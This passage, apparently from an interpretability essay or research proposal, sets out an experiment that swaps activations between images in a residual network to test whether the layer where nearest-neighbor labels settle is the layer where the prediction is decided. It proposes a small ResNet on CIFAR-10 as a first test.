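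3. Find the nearest neighbors of $\tilde{r}_\ell$ and check whether their majority label has changed to the donor's.
4. Run the remaining layers and record whether the network's prediction has changed to the donor's.
5. Repeat with random directions and a change of equal size, and with donors from the recipient's own predicted class. Neither should have much effect.
6. Swap everything except the chosen directions, to see whether the prediction follows the donor while the neighbors still favor the recipient's class.

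If neighbor agreement marks the decision, swaps should begin to control the prediction at about the layer where each input's neighbors settle. For inputs whose neighbors settle at layer 3, the prediction should switch to the donor's at an earlier layer than for inputs whose neighbors settle at layer 9. Matching averages wouldn't be enough, because neighbor agreement and the effect of swaps could both rise with depth for unrelated reasons. If a swap changes the neighbors but not the prediction, the neighbors reflect something that later layers don't use, like the first number in the small example. If the prediction switches to the donor's before the neighbors agree, the decisive information is already present, but in a part of the representation too small to dominate the distances.

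For mispredictions, one can vary the test by replacing only what a single block adds, since each block in a residual network adds its output to what it received. Cat C from the earlier example had mostly cats as neighbors up to layer 2 and mostly dogs from layer 3 on. One would replace what layer 3 adds for C with what it adds for a correctly classified cat, and separately do the same at layers 2 and 4. If only the change at layer 3 restored the answer "cat", then C's neighbor labels changed at a layer that contributed to the error.

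No published study appears to have done this. Huang and Chang came closest, but they used linear classifiers instead of neighbors and didn't compare the timing for individual images. Yıldırım swapped activations for thousands of images without reading neighbor labels, and the tabular study combined neighbor votes with removed layers but not with swaps between inputs. A small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 would be enough for a first attempt.
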